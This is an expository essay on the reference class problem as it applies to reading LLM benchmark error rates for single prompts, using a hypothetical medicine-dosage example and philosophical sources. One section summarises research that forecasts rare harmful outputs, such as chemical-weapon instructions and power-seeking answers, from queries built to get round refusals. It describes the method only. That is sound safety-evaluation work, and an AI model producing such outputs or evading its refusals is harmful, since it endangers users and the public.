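# The reference class problem: applying benchmark frequencies to individual prompts

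## What does a benchmark percentage say about a single prompt?

People usually estimate the probability of a single event from how often similar events have turned out that way. But any event belongs to many classes, and the frequencies differ between them. An insurer estimating the chance that a particular customer will die this year can look at people of her age, people in her trade or people with her illness, and each group will have its own death rate. In probability theory, this difficulty is called the reference class problem. It also arises when someone uses a language model's benchmark score to judge whether its next answer will be right.

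A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, the questions or instructions that a user would type, together with a method for marking the replies. A short script can mark multiple-choice questions by comparing the model's letter with an answer key. For open questions, a person or a second language model marks the reply against a reference answer. Each prompt usually gets a mark of 1 or 0, and the test score is the average of those marks. The *benchmark frequency* is the share of a benchmark's prompts on which a model shows a given outcome. A model with 90% accuracy has a benchmark frequency of 10% for errors.

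Many published figures are even further removed from any single prompt because they average across benchmarks. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) averages each model's scores within each benchmark, then averages the results, weighting every benchmark equally. If one benchmark had 200 prompts and another 2,000, each prompt in the smaller one would count ten times as much. The final number comes with a standard error, which measures how much an average would tend to move if the testers drew a new set of similar prompts, not how far a single prompt's result may be from the average. If a model gets 10% of 2,000 prompts wrong, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, but each answer is either right (0% error) or wrong (100% error), so it differs from the average by 10 or 90 points.

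People who forecast model performance treat predicting an average score and predicting a single result as separate tasks. *PIE* (2025), which estimates the quality of one particular output, contrasts this with work that infers scores "only for entire datasets in aggregate". The tasks differ because very different patterns of failure can produce the same average. A model that scores 90% might have about a one in ten chance of failing on each prompt (though philosophers dispute whether a single prompt has a chance of its own), or it might fail every time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest.

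### From a class to a case

Philosophers use the name *direct inference* for the step from a percentage to a single case. Paul Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, gives it two premises. One is that a share *r* of the members of some class *R* have an outcome *T*. The other is that the case *c* is a member of *R*. The conclusion is that the probability that *c* has the outcome is *r*. The share itself is a plain ratio of counts:

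$$\mathrm{freq}(T \mid R) = \frac{|T \cap R|}{|R|}$$

Thorn takes the premises to be a *reason* for the conclusion, which is weaker than proof because further information can defeat it. He uses "probability" to mean the degree of confidence that is rational given a person's evidence, so two people with different evidence can rationally arrive at different numbers.

The class *R* is the reference class, which *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* defines as any set that contains the individual and for which "suitable statistics" exist. For a language model, the individual is the *target prompt*, the single new prompt for which someone wants a probability, and a reference class is a set of prompts that contains it and whose observed frequency might apply to it. Because a new prompt is by definition not in the benchmark, the class has to be something wider, such as "questions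 about medicines", of which the benchmark holds a sample. Every direct inference from a benchmark to a new prompt therefore depends on the assumption that the sample is fair.

To forecast whether a woman, Alice, will die within twelve months, an insurer picks a class of people that includes her and reports the proportion who died. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes the practice this way and points out that Alice belongs to a great many such classes. The two premises of this inference allow the insurer to use any class that includes her and whose deaths someone has counted.

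Thorn gives an everyday example. Robert lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor of a building where 60% of the people in south-facing apartments own a car and 40% of the people on the third floor do. The probability that Robert owns a car is 0.6 if we reason from the first group and 0.4 if we reason from the second. Both arguments have true premises and the same form, so any objection to either one must rest on something else. Arguments that use "all" and "none" instead of percentages never conflict in this way. If everyone in a south-facing apartment owned a car and nobody on the third floor did, then nobody could live in a south-facing apartment on the third floor, as Robert does.

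### The dosage example

A hypothetical benchmark has 2,000 prompts on many topics and in several languages, and the model being tested answers 200 of them incorrectly. Some prompts are questions about medicine dosages, some are in Portuguese, and a few are both.

| Class of prompts | Prompts | Wrong answers | Frequency of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Dosage questions | 200 | 40 | 20% |
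| Prompts in Portuguese | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Dosage questions in Portuguese | 10 | 2 | 20% |

A user types a new question, the *target prompt*, asking in Portuguese how much of a medicine to take. It is the general sort of prompt that the benchmark covers, which suggests a 10% chance of error. It is also a dosage question, which suggests 20%, and it is in Portuguese, which suggests 30%. The 10% is the *base rate*, the frequency over the widest class under consideration, and the only one of these figures that a reader of the headline score would know.

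The ten prompts in the bottom row of the table form a *cell*, a set of prompts that share a particular combination of features, here topic and language. They resemble the target most closely, but two errors in ten prompts is very weak evidence for an error rate of 20%. With one more error, the cell's rate would have been 30%, the same as for the Portuguese prompts, and with one fewer it would have been 10%, the same as for the whole benchmark.

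The frequencies in the larger classes also don't determine the cell's frequency. If the testers had published only the first three rows and the size of the cell, the forty wrong answers among the dosage questions and thirty among the Portuguese prompts would have been compatible with any number of errors in the cell, from none to all ten. Thorn states the general point that the frequencies in two classes place no constraint on the frequency in their overlap unless one of the two frequencies is 0 or 1.

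Very small counts can sometimes settle an individual case, as they do in a well-known example. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses the philosopher Bolinger's case of a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid. Ten spectators are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians, and Roth and Tolbert ask on what basis anyone could prefer one class to another. But Alfred must have paid, because nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, only ten people paid in total, and he is the only person in both groups. The example still illustrates the problem, and slightly larger numbers would remove this flaw. Counting like this doesn't help in the dosage example.

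### John Smith in Madeira

The problem is older than language models. In *Logic of Chance* (1866), the English logician John Venn considers whether John Smith, a man of fifty, will live another ten years. Venn objects to the seemingly obvious method of counting how many men of fifty do, because Smith has an indefinite number of properties. He therefore belongs to an indefinite number of classes, and none of them is the only right one for him. For instance, he may also be English and have tuberculosis.

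Venn thought that this difficulty came in a mild form and an aggravated one. It is mild when the classes are nested, as Englishmen are within men and men within animals. Narrower classes then give more apt statistics, and the only question is how far to narrow them before too few cases remain. The aggravated form appears when the classes overlap without one containing the other. In Venn's invented example, nine out of ten Englishmen suffer harm from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten consumptives benefit. These statistics are compatible, but they don't settle whether a consumptive Englishman should go, because nearly all such men might die there or nearly all might recover without changing either figure. Venn concedes that in practice most people would go by the man's consumption and ignore his nationality. That is surely sensible, but it relies on knowledge of disease that neither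 statistic contains.

The name came later, with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. In a passage of 1949, which *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) reprints, he wrote that anyone who wants a probability for a single coming event has to begin by placing it in "a suitable reference class". The same event fits into many such classes, which yield different probabilities, and Reichenbach called this ambiguity the problem of the reference class. (He also had advice on which class to choose, much in the spirit of Venn's remarks on narrowing.)

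*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that there is no reference class problem, because people construct probabilities rather than discover them. The paper separates a metaphysical version of the problem, which troubles only those who believe that each event has one true probability, from an epistemic version, about how to choose a class when different choices lead to different numbers. Its argument may well eliminate the metaphysical version, but it is less clear that it helps the person with the dosage question, who still has to choose among three numbers.

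For the epistemic version Roth and Tolbert give an exact condition. Let *e* be the target prompt, let *F*(*e*) be 1 if the model answers it wrongly and 0 if it does not, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be two reference classes. A conflict arises when *e* belongs to both classes, neither class contains the other, and

$$\Pr[F(e)=1 \mid e \in S_1] \neq \Pr[F(e)=1 \mid e \in S_2].$$

The dosage questions and the Portuguese prompts meet every condition in the definition of a conflict. Their frequencies differ (20% and 30%), and neither class contains the other, because the benchmark has 190 dosage questions in other languages and 90 Portuguese prompts on other topics. The base rate of 10% differs from both, but the whole benchmark contains both classes, so this disagreement is of Venn's mild sort and is not a conflict under the definition. It still matters, because the headline figure is often the only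 one a user has.

### More prompts and better marking

Benchmark percentages can mislead for other reasons too, and the remedies for those reasons do nothing for a conflict between classes.

Part of the gap between 20% and 30% might be luck. The standard error is about 2.8 points for the 200 dosage questions and about 4.6 points for the 100 Portuguese prompts, so the ten-point gap is slightly less than two standard errors of the difference, which is not conclusive. Sampling error shrinks as the number of prompts grows. If the testers wrote a million more prompts for each class and the frequencies settled at exactly 20% and 30%, sampling error would be negligible, but the target prompt would still be both a dosage question and a prompt in Portuguese. Roth and Tolbert's condition is about the true rates in the classes and doesn't depend on sample size, so a larger sample would not remove the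 problem.

Testers with unlimited prompts could also fill the cell, find the exact frequency for dosage questions in Portuguese, and use that. Venn likewise recommended that an insurance office make a separate calculation for consumptive Englishmen and use it for them instead of its other tables. This helps, but the target prompt has other features as well. It may be about a child, and questions about children's doses, taken over all languages, only partly overlap with dosage questions in Portuguese. If their frequency is different, the testers again have two conflicting figures. They can measure children's dosage questions in Portuguese too, but the user may also have given the child's weight in pounds. Roth and Tolbert describe where this narrowing ends in the case of Alice: an insurer who insists that everyone in the class be identical to her in every way will find the class empty.

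Faulty marking is a separate problem and can be severe. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested five models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and a script that marked each reply by its first character. The script failed on replies that began with reasoning instead of the answer letter. Measured accuracy fell by 72–88%, and two independent repairs recovered 93.8% and 102.7% of the loss, so faulty marking caused nearly all of the drop.

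A fault like that could easily affect one class more than another. Portuguese uses a decimal comma, so a script written to match "2.5 mg" might reject a correct "2,5 mg". Some of the 30% could then be an artefact, and the testers should check. But suppose they fix the script, so that every mark is correct, and the figure is still 30%. The frequencies for dosage questions and for Portuguese prompts then still differ. Better marking could remove the conflict only if the corrected figures happened to be the same.

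### What turns on the number

For some purposes the choice of reference class hardly matters. A company that expects 10,000 prompts in the same mixture as the benchmark, and wants to know how many complaints to prepare for, can use the 10% error rate to plan for about 1,000 errors. Similarly, Venn's insurance office could charge John Smith by either the English table or the consumptive one and still cover its claims in the long run, as long as its mix of customers stayed the same.

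Decisions about single replies are another matter. Suppose that the company can send a reply to a pharmacist for review before the user sees it, that a review costs €5 and catches every error, and that an error which slips through costs €20 on average. Review is then worth its price whenever the probability of error exceeds 5/20, or 25%. By the Portuguese figure the expected loss without review is €6, and the reply should go to the pharmacist. By the dosage figure it is €4, and the reply should go straight out. Two employees could agree on every count in the table and on both costs, and still give opposite instructions. (If an error cost €200, the threshold would be 2.5% and all three frequencies would lead to review, so the dispute is only worth having when the threshold falls between the candidates.)

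The choice of reference class can also determine whether a whole kind of use is allowed. A clinic that bars any tool that errs more than a quarter of the time would allow the model based on its error rate for dosage questions but bar it based on its error rate for Portuguese prompts. The rule then gives conflicting answers when a Portuguese-speaking patient wants to ask about a dose. Roth and Tolbert describe a hospital that predicts which patients will return within twelve weeks and offers nurses' home visits to those with the highest predicted risk. Two equally well-supported prediction methods can send the nurses to different patients.

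The user has to decide whether to rely on the reply when she takes her medicine. If the reply has a 10% chance of being wrong, she might follow it for a mild medicine, but at 30% she would probably call a pharmacist first.

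## Does a single prompt have an error rate of its own?

Philosophers of probability disagree about whether a single prompt has a true probability of error. The two employees who gave opposite instructions about the pharmacist might still agree that the target prompt does, and that one of their figures is closer to the true value.

The mathematician Richard von Mises held that a probability belongs to a long sequence of trials and never to a single one, so it makes no sense to speak of the probability that one particular man will die this year. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the definition behind this view. If the share of heads in *N* tosses of a coin, $f_N$, settles towards a limit *p* as *N* grows, then *p* is the probability of heads in that sequence. The definition does not assign *p* to any individual toss. By this standard, it is meaningless to say that a model has a 10% chance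 of getting a particular prompt wrong, even if it gets 10% of such prompts wrong.

The view does guard against a real mistake. Dawid discusses an argument by Hart and colleagues (2007) about a card game that a player wins 75% of the time. Their 95% interval for the win rate was 74–76% over 10,000 deals and 12–99% for a single deal. Dawid objects that the win rate on a single deal can only be 0 or 100%, so the 12–99% interval describes nothing. An error bar on a single prompt would be the same sort of interval.

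But the woman with the dosage question has to decide what to do with the reply, and von Mises gives her no probability to use. Most people who define probability by frequency do apply it to the next toss, and Dawid reports general agreement that they may, provided that all the tosses are repeated trials "under identical conditions". That condition is plausible for coin tosses but much less so for benchmark prompts about different medicines. Few philosophers still defend frequency theories. One who does, Hubert, tries to derive long-run frequencies from physics in *Reviving Frequentism* (2020), and accepts that his theory won't recover everything people ordinarily say about probability.

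Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the rival theories face the same difficulty. He separates the metaphysical version of the problem from the epistemic one, and solves the metaphysical version by treating conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually define the probability of *A* given *B* as a ratio of two unconditional probabilities, but Hájek starts with the conditional probability itself. On his account, there is no single probability that the model gets the target prompt wrong. There is one probability given that it is a dosage question and another given that it is in Portuguese. These don't contradict each other, just as a village can be 20 km from one town and 30 km from another.

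Hájek concedes that the epistemic problem survives this. The user knows both facts about her prompt and still needs one number, and Hájek has objections to the obvious advice to use the narrowest class. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* adds that even a conditional probability is less definite than it looks. Hájek supposed that a frequentist could at least state the probability that John Smith will live to 61, given that he is a consumptive Englishman of 50, but different mortality tables give different answers. Similarly, the probability of an error given that the prompt is a dosage question in Portuguese is undefined until someone decides whose questions to count.

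Some writers on medicine, including Jonathan Fuller, have proposed reading the number as the doctor's own degree of confidence about this patient. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misses the hard part, deciding which objective considerations to rely on. The reply seems right, because calling 20% and 30% degrees of confidence doesn't help anyone choose between them.

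### From groups to individuals, and the other way round

Dawid sorts theories of probability by whether they reason from groups to individuals or from individuals to groups. Reasoning from a group's frequency to an individual works for someone who has no reason to tell the group's members apart, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. The members don't have to be identical. A teacher may know that some students are brighter than others, but as long as she doesn't know which, she can use the overall failure rate for any of them. Once she learns that Karl is bright, she can no longer use that rate for him. Similarly, someone who has seen only the headline score can reasonably use 10% for the target prompt, but not after reading the table by topic and language.

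The opposite route takes individual forecasts as given, wherever they came from, and tests them against what happens in groups. Suppose it rains every other day and a forecaster always announces a 50% chance of rain. Over a year, her average forecast matches the share of rainy days. On odd-numbered days alone, it doesn't match, because her average is still 50% while the share of rainy days is either 0 or 100%. A stricter test checks the forecasts on every subset that someone could pick out using only the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid cites a theorem that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such test, their forecasts must come closer and closer to agreement as the sequence goes on.

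This result is surprising because it starts from group frequencies and almost fixes the individual numbers. But it applies only to forecasters who have the same information. A forecaster who sees only the topic of each prompt can pass all her tests by announcing 20% for dosage questions, and another who sees only the language can pass all of his by announcing 30% for Portuguese. The theorem also describes an endless sequence, and Dawid warns that usually nobody can compute the numbers it singles out. Instead of choosing a class, the user has to choose a body of information, which is much the same choice.

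*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* treats every probability as the output of a prediction method and does not look for a true number for the individual case. Someone first reduces the situation to an abstraction ("a dosage question"), then applies a function, such as a look-up table, that turns the abstraction into a number. Even casino odds for roulette come from such a method, because they ignore details of the wheel and the ball. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used such details to predict roulette better than the official odds.

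What makes predictions useful, on this view, is calibration on a finite set of cases. If $p_i$ is the prediction for case *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 when the outcome occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the predictions are calibrated on the set when

$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i .$$

The sum then gives the number of errors but not where they are, and if every error in the set does the same harm, it is also enough to work out the total harm. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so a person should choose one calibrated on the sets she cares about. This is why the paper denies there is a reference class problem.

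Suppose the company from the previous section follows this advice. A review costs €5 and an error that slips through costs €20. For the benchmark's 100 Portuguese prompts, reviewing everything would cost €500 and reviewing nothing would cost 30 × €20 = €600, so a manager responsible for Portuguese customers should order reviews. For the 200 dosage questions, reviewing everything would cost €1,000 and reviewing nothing €800, so a manager responsible for medicines should not order them. Each manager has a calibrated method and a sound policy for their own set, yet they disagree about the ten prompts in both sets.

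The user is worse off than the managers, because her set has only one member. *A Unifying Perspective* acknowledges that calibration on so small a set is "too big of an assumption" for rare, grave decisions such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer. It recommends judging policies instead of single acts, and suggests more caution when the stakes are high and the cases few. It also argues, fairly, that good calibration in the past gives *some* reason to trust the next prediction, but that reason applies to both the 20% and the 30%.

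### Running the same prompt again

These arguments were developed for people and weather. John Smith lives only once, so nobody can measure how often he would die in Madeira by repeating his life there. Testers, however, can run the same prompt as often as they like.

A language model writes its reply in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens get picked. The same question can therefore bring "5 ml" in one run and "15 ml" in the next. The *per-prompt rate* is the share of repeated runs of one exact input, under fixed settings, that show a given outcome. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*,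 use the matching quantity for success, $\rho(x)$, for agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. They treat $\rho(x)$ as a fixed and generally unknown property of the task *x* for a particular agent and grader. The error rate is then

$$\varepsilon(x) = 1 - \rho(x).$$

Per-prompt error rates avoid the problem Venn found with narrow classes, which is that they contain too few cases. Testers can run a single exact prompt as many times as they are willing to pay for.

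Dawid gives the example of Karl, who is about to sit a Statistics examination. Karl's risk of failing could be his failure rate over all his other examinations, the rate at which other students fail Statistics, or the rate at which he would fail Statistics if he sat it repeatedly. For a language model, these correspond to its benchmark frequency, the share of other models that get this prompt wrong, and the per-prompt rate. The three will usually differ. Dawid notes that the rate from Karl's own repeated attempts is special because no further results from other students or examinations would change it.

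Dawid then questions this by supposing that each failure saps Karl's confidence and each pass builds it up. He compares this to an urn with one red and one green ball, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red draws eventually settles down, but it could settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on luck in the early draws. Karl's long-run failure rate would likewise depend partly on his early luck, which makes it a strange measure of his risk on the first attempt. This problem doesn't arise for a language model if nothing carries over from one run to the next, but an agent that keeps notes between runs could be more like Karl.

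### What one failure implies

The different patterns of failure that can lie behind a benchmark frequency of 10% come apart when testers rerun a prompt that has just failed. If they pick a prompt at random, the probability that it fails twice in a row is the average of $\varepsilon^2$ over the benchmark. Dividing by the probability that it fails once gives

$$\Pr(\text{fails again} \mid \text{failed once}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]} = \mu + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}{\mu},$$

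where $\mu$ is the benchmark frequency and $\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$ is the variance of the error rates between prompts. If all prompts have the same rate, the variance is zero and the failure carries no information about the next run.

| Pattern behind a 10% benchmark frequency | Next run fails, after one failure | Next run fails, after one correct answer | Expected repeat failures among 200 failed prompts |
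|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails in 10% of runs | 10% | 10% | 20 |
| A fifth of prompts fail in half their runs, the rest never | 50% | 5.6% | 100 |
| A tenth of prompts always fail, the rest never | 100% | 0% | 200 |

So the testers in the dosage example could learn a lot by rerunning their 200 failures and counting how many fail again.

The existing counts can rule out the row in which every prompt fails in 10% of runs, without any reruns. At that rate, the 200 dosage questions would have produced about 20 errors and the 100 Portuguese prompts about 10. The actual counts of 40 and 30 are each more than four standard deviations too high. A uniform rate is the only pattern that would avoid the reference class problem, because every class would have the same underlying rate and the headline figure would be right for every prompt.

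The pattern also matters to anyone who uses a model repeatedly. Suppose a user runs one randomly chosen prompt five times and needs every answer to be correct. If every prompt fails in 10% of runs, the probability of success is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If a tenth of the prompts always fail and the rest never do, it is 90%. Milletarì and Kundu therefore advise testers to calculate such probabilities for each task before averaging them.

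### Variation within prompts and between them

Milletarì and Kundu also give a formula that keeps the two sources of variation apart. Suppose that testers draw *M* tasks at random from a wider population and run each one *N* times. The variance of the average success rate, which is the square of its standard error, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{NM}.$$

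Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the success rates between tasks, and the other term comes from luck within tasks. More runs shrink only the part due to luck.

A simulated table of 20 tasks, with 20 runs of each, illustrates this. A computer drew each task's success rate uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the average result was 0.48. The standard error is 0.073 if the 20 tasks are treated as the sample, but 0.025 if all 400 runs are pooled as though each were a separate task. The pooled figure is far too small for estimating the average success rate on new tasks. It is slightly too large for the same 20 tasks, where the only uncertainty comes from chance variation between runs of each task and the standard error is 0.020. Even with endless reruns of those 20 tasks, the standard error for new tasks would still be about 0.065.

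For a single new task, the relevant quantity is $\tau$ itself, not any of these figures. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\tau$ is about 0.29, so a new task's own rate will typically be some 29 points from the average, however precisely the testers have measured that average.

Results from a real agent also show that an average success rate can rise while the rates on many individual tasks fall. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks. The average success rate rose in all five of its business settings. In banking, it rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the measured rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Across all five settings, the measured rate fell on 126 of 507 tasks. Some of those falls must be noise, since only 164 of the 417 changes in either direction were large enough for a 95% interval to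 exclude zero. Still, a customer whose task really had become less reliable would have seen only the improved average.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

Per-prompt rates are most useful for failures so rare that one run per prompt would probably miss them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term *elicitation probability* for the probability that a sampled reply to a given query shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. They found that many queries that seem not to produce the behaviour have small but non-zero elicitation probabilities. If 10,000 people each send a query with an elicitation probability of 0.05%, there is an over 99% chance that at least one of them gets the instructions.

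Much of the risk usually lies with the few worst queries, and a developer who has tested 1,000 queries has probably not seen the worst of the next 100,000. Jones and colleagues extrapolate to it. They convert each query's elicitation probability *p* into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which spreads out the very small values. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line,

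$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they read off the score at which this share is 1/*n*, and convert it back into a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution resembles one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the line is approximately straight.

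Suppose that $-\log p$ is 8 for the worst of 100 queries and 4 for the worst of 1,000, which means elicitation probabilities of about 0.03% and 1.8%. If the line holds, every further tenfold increase in queries halves $-\log p$ again, so the worst of 10,000 queries would have an elicitation probability of about 14%, and the worst of 100,000 about 37%. A behaviour that hardly ever appears in testing could therefore be common for some query after release.

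Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 queries about each, written by a language model. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. In most of these experiments, they computed the probability of one particular harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities instead of rerunning queries. This takes far less computation but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment that did rerun queries, usually 100 times each, 75% of the forecasts were right about when the worst query would exceed an elicitation probability of 50%.

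The method assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and add that attackers may adapt to a model and users may find new uses for it. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and a line through ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. A more basic limitation for the present question is that the forecast concerns the worst of *n* queries from some source and doesn't identify which query that will be. It starts with a rate for each query but ends with a statement about a class, which somebody has to choose by deciding whose queries to sample.

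### The limits of rerunning

To measure an error rate, someone has to know which replies are errors. Jones and colleagues could search replies for the word "bleach" because they knew what a harmful answer would contain. The woman with the dosage question doesn't know the right dose. If she runs the prompt 20 times and gets "5 ml" every time, the per-prompt error rate is probably close to 0 or close to 1, but she can't tell which from the runs. She would learn more if the replies disagreed. If 12 replies recommend 5 ml and 8 recommend 15 ml, and only one dose is right, the error rate must be roughly 40% or more.

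If the company's pharmacist marked 20 reruns and found them all correct, the company could be 95% confident only that the prompt's error rate is below about 14%. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual formula misleadingly gives a standard error of zero when all the runs agree. That 14% bound is low enough to send the reply without review when the threshold is 25%. If an error cost €200 and the threshold were 2.5%, the company would need about 119 runs without an error. By then the pharmacist would already know the right dose and could just tell the user. Measuring a per-prompt rate makes sense for questions that many people will send in identical form, but rarely for a question that someone has just typed.

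The rate also depends on how the software picks tokens. If the operator sets the temperature to zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the model gives nearly the same reply every time and the per-prompt rate is close to 0 or 1. Jones and colleagues used questions with two possible answers for some of their tests. On such a question, raising the probability of the bad answer from 49% to 51% changes its rate at temperature zero from 0 to 1. The user doesn't know which rate her prompt has, so she still has to estimate it from the 10%, 20% and 30% of the larger classes.

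Dawid similarly argues that with enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air, the outcome of a coin toss might become perfectly predictable, and its "deep" probability would be 0 or 1 (quantum effects aside). A language model at ordinary sampling temperatures is much the same. Its random choices typically come from a starting number called a seed, and if the seed and everything else are fixed, so is the reply. A per-prompt error rate is therefore a frequency over runs with different seeds. Those runs form a reference class like any other, although an unusually good one, since nothing anyone knows about a seed bears on the right dose of a medicine.

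The most awkward limit is that the rate belongs to one exact input. That input includes the user's wording, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and whatever the model's tools return, so an update to a database of medicines could change the rate. Experiments by Jones and colleagues give some idea of how much these can matter. In one, all the queries about a given substance asked for the same information, but some were far more likely to get it than others. In another, they kept the questions fixed and used 100,000 system prompts that gave the model different jobs and personalities. They could forecast the highest probability of a bad answer, such as a power-seeking one, with an average error of 0.05. There would have been nothing to forecast if wording and system prompts made no difference. But the queries were attempts to get round a model's refusals, not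 ordinary people's paraphrases, and the forecasts were about extremes. The experiments therefore show that a change of wording can make a large difference, but provide little evidence of how often it does.

A tester who compares wordings also has to check the marking each time, because a new wording can change the format of the replies and make the marking script fail, as happened in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*.

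Suppose there are five common ways to type the dosage question in Portuguese, and a pharmacist marks enough runs of each to establish error rates of 0%, 0%, 5%, 10% and 60%. A user who has typed one of them should go by the rate for that version. A clinic deciding whether to trust the model with this question needs an average over the versions. With equal weights, the average is 15%. If four out of five patients use the version that fails 60% of the time, and the rest are split evenly among the other four, the average is about 49%.

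## Can a rule choose the right class or combine several?

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class for which suitable statistics exist. In the dosage example, the dosage questions are a narrower class than the whole benchmark, and their 200 prompts give a fairly steady frequency. Under this rule, anyone who knows the target prompt's topic should replace the overall 10% with 20%. But the Portuguese prompts are also a narrower class than the whole benchmark, and their frequency is 30%. The only listed class inside both is the cell of Portuguese dosage questions, which has ten prompts.

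There is an argument for preferring narrow classes, which Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, attributes to Thorn. Suppose a forecaster gives the same probability *v* to all *n* members of a class, and we measure her inaccuracy by the average squared gap between *v* and the outcomes, where $y_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v-y_i)^2 .$$

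*S* is smallest when *v* equals the frequency in that class. If half of all dosage questions in Portuguese went wrong, a forecaster would score 0.34 by announcing 20% for each of them and 0.25 by announcing 50%. Wallmann objects that this assumes the forecaster wants to be accurate on average over exactly this class. The woman with the dosage question wants instead to make the best decision about one prompt.

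### Trouble with "narrowest" and "reliable"

Hájek has several objections to the advice. One is that "reliable" is vague, and how reliable the statistics need to be depends on the stakes. Two hundred prompts may be enough for a company that loses €20 per error, but not for a hospital where an error could kill someone. Two people with the same table could then use different classes and get different probabilities only because one has more to lose, which is odd if the probability is supposed to reflect the evidence.

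He also objects that two classes may be equally narrow, and that many can't be compared for narrowness at all. If "narrower" means "contained in", neither the dosage questions nor the Portuguese prompts are narrower. If it means "smaller", the Portuguese prompts are narrower, because there are 100 of them and 200 dosage questions. But those counts only reflect how many prompts the testers happened to write. Another 150 in Portuguese would reverse the order, even if the error rates stayed the same.

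The narrowest possible class contains only the case itself, here the next reply the user receives. Its error frequency is either 0 or 100%, and nobody knows which. Thorn points out in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* that if narrower classes always took priority, this class would override every useful statistic.

Someone could also build a narrow class to order. Take the target prompt together with the 40 dosage questions that the model got wrong. This class lies inside the class of dosage questions (once we count the target as one of them), and at least 40 of its 41 members are errors. If we use the 160 correct answers instead, the error rate is below 1%. Kyburg first noticed this difficulty, and most later theories just require that the class correspond to a "projectable" property, one suitable for generalising from, without fully saying which properties those are. A simple ban on classes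 of the form "either this or that" would go too far. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* gives the example of a statistic that 2% of babies in two particular populations, taken together, have Tay-Sachs disease. A doctor should be able to use that for a baby from either one. (Wesley Salmon preferred the *broadest* class that no relevant feature divides any further, which at least rules out classes built like this.)

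### When neither class is narrower

Later philosophers turned Reichenbach's advice into explicit rules about when one direct inference defeats another. Thorn states two rules for inferences with inconsistent conclusions. If one inference uses a more specific class, it defeats the other. If neither class is more specific, the inferences defeat each other. Under the first rule, the 20% for dosage questions and the 30% for Portuguese prompts each defeat the headline 10%. Under the second, the 20% and the 30% defeat each other, so the user has no number left.

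Kyburg (2013), in *Objective Probability*, a paper first written in the 1980s, describes this as a procedure. The reasoner lists every class that the case belongs to, with its frequency. Wherever two rows disagree, the reasoner deletes the wider class, or both classes if neither contains the other. This can eliminate every row, as it would if the testers had published only the first three rows of the table.

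Kyburg's remedy was to use intervals instead of exact frequencies. Every class has an interval, even if it is only 0–100%, and two intervals conflict only when neither lies inside the other. The class whose only member is the case itself has the interval 0–100%, which contains every other interval and so conflicts with none of them.

In the dosage example, the usual 95% intervals are roughly 9–11% for the whole benchmark, 15–26% for dosage questions, 21–40% for Portuguese prompts and 3–56% for the cell. The intervals for the two middle classes overlap without one lying inside the other, so those classes eliminate each other, and both eliminate the whole benchmark. The cell conflicts with none of them, so the procedure returns 3–56%. That seems a fair summary of what we can learn from ten prompts. But the company reviews replies when the probability of error is above 25%, so it can't use a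 range of 3–56% to decide whether to review the reply.

Kyburg's system may give no information when there is no data on people who belong to both classes. Suppose that 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers develop heart disease, and Fred belongs to both groups. In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Fahiem Bacchus and colleagues write that the system concludes only that Fred's probability of heart disease is between 0 and 1. They think this is too cautious, because people want probabilities precisely when they can't deduce an answer.

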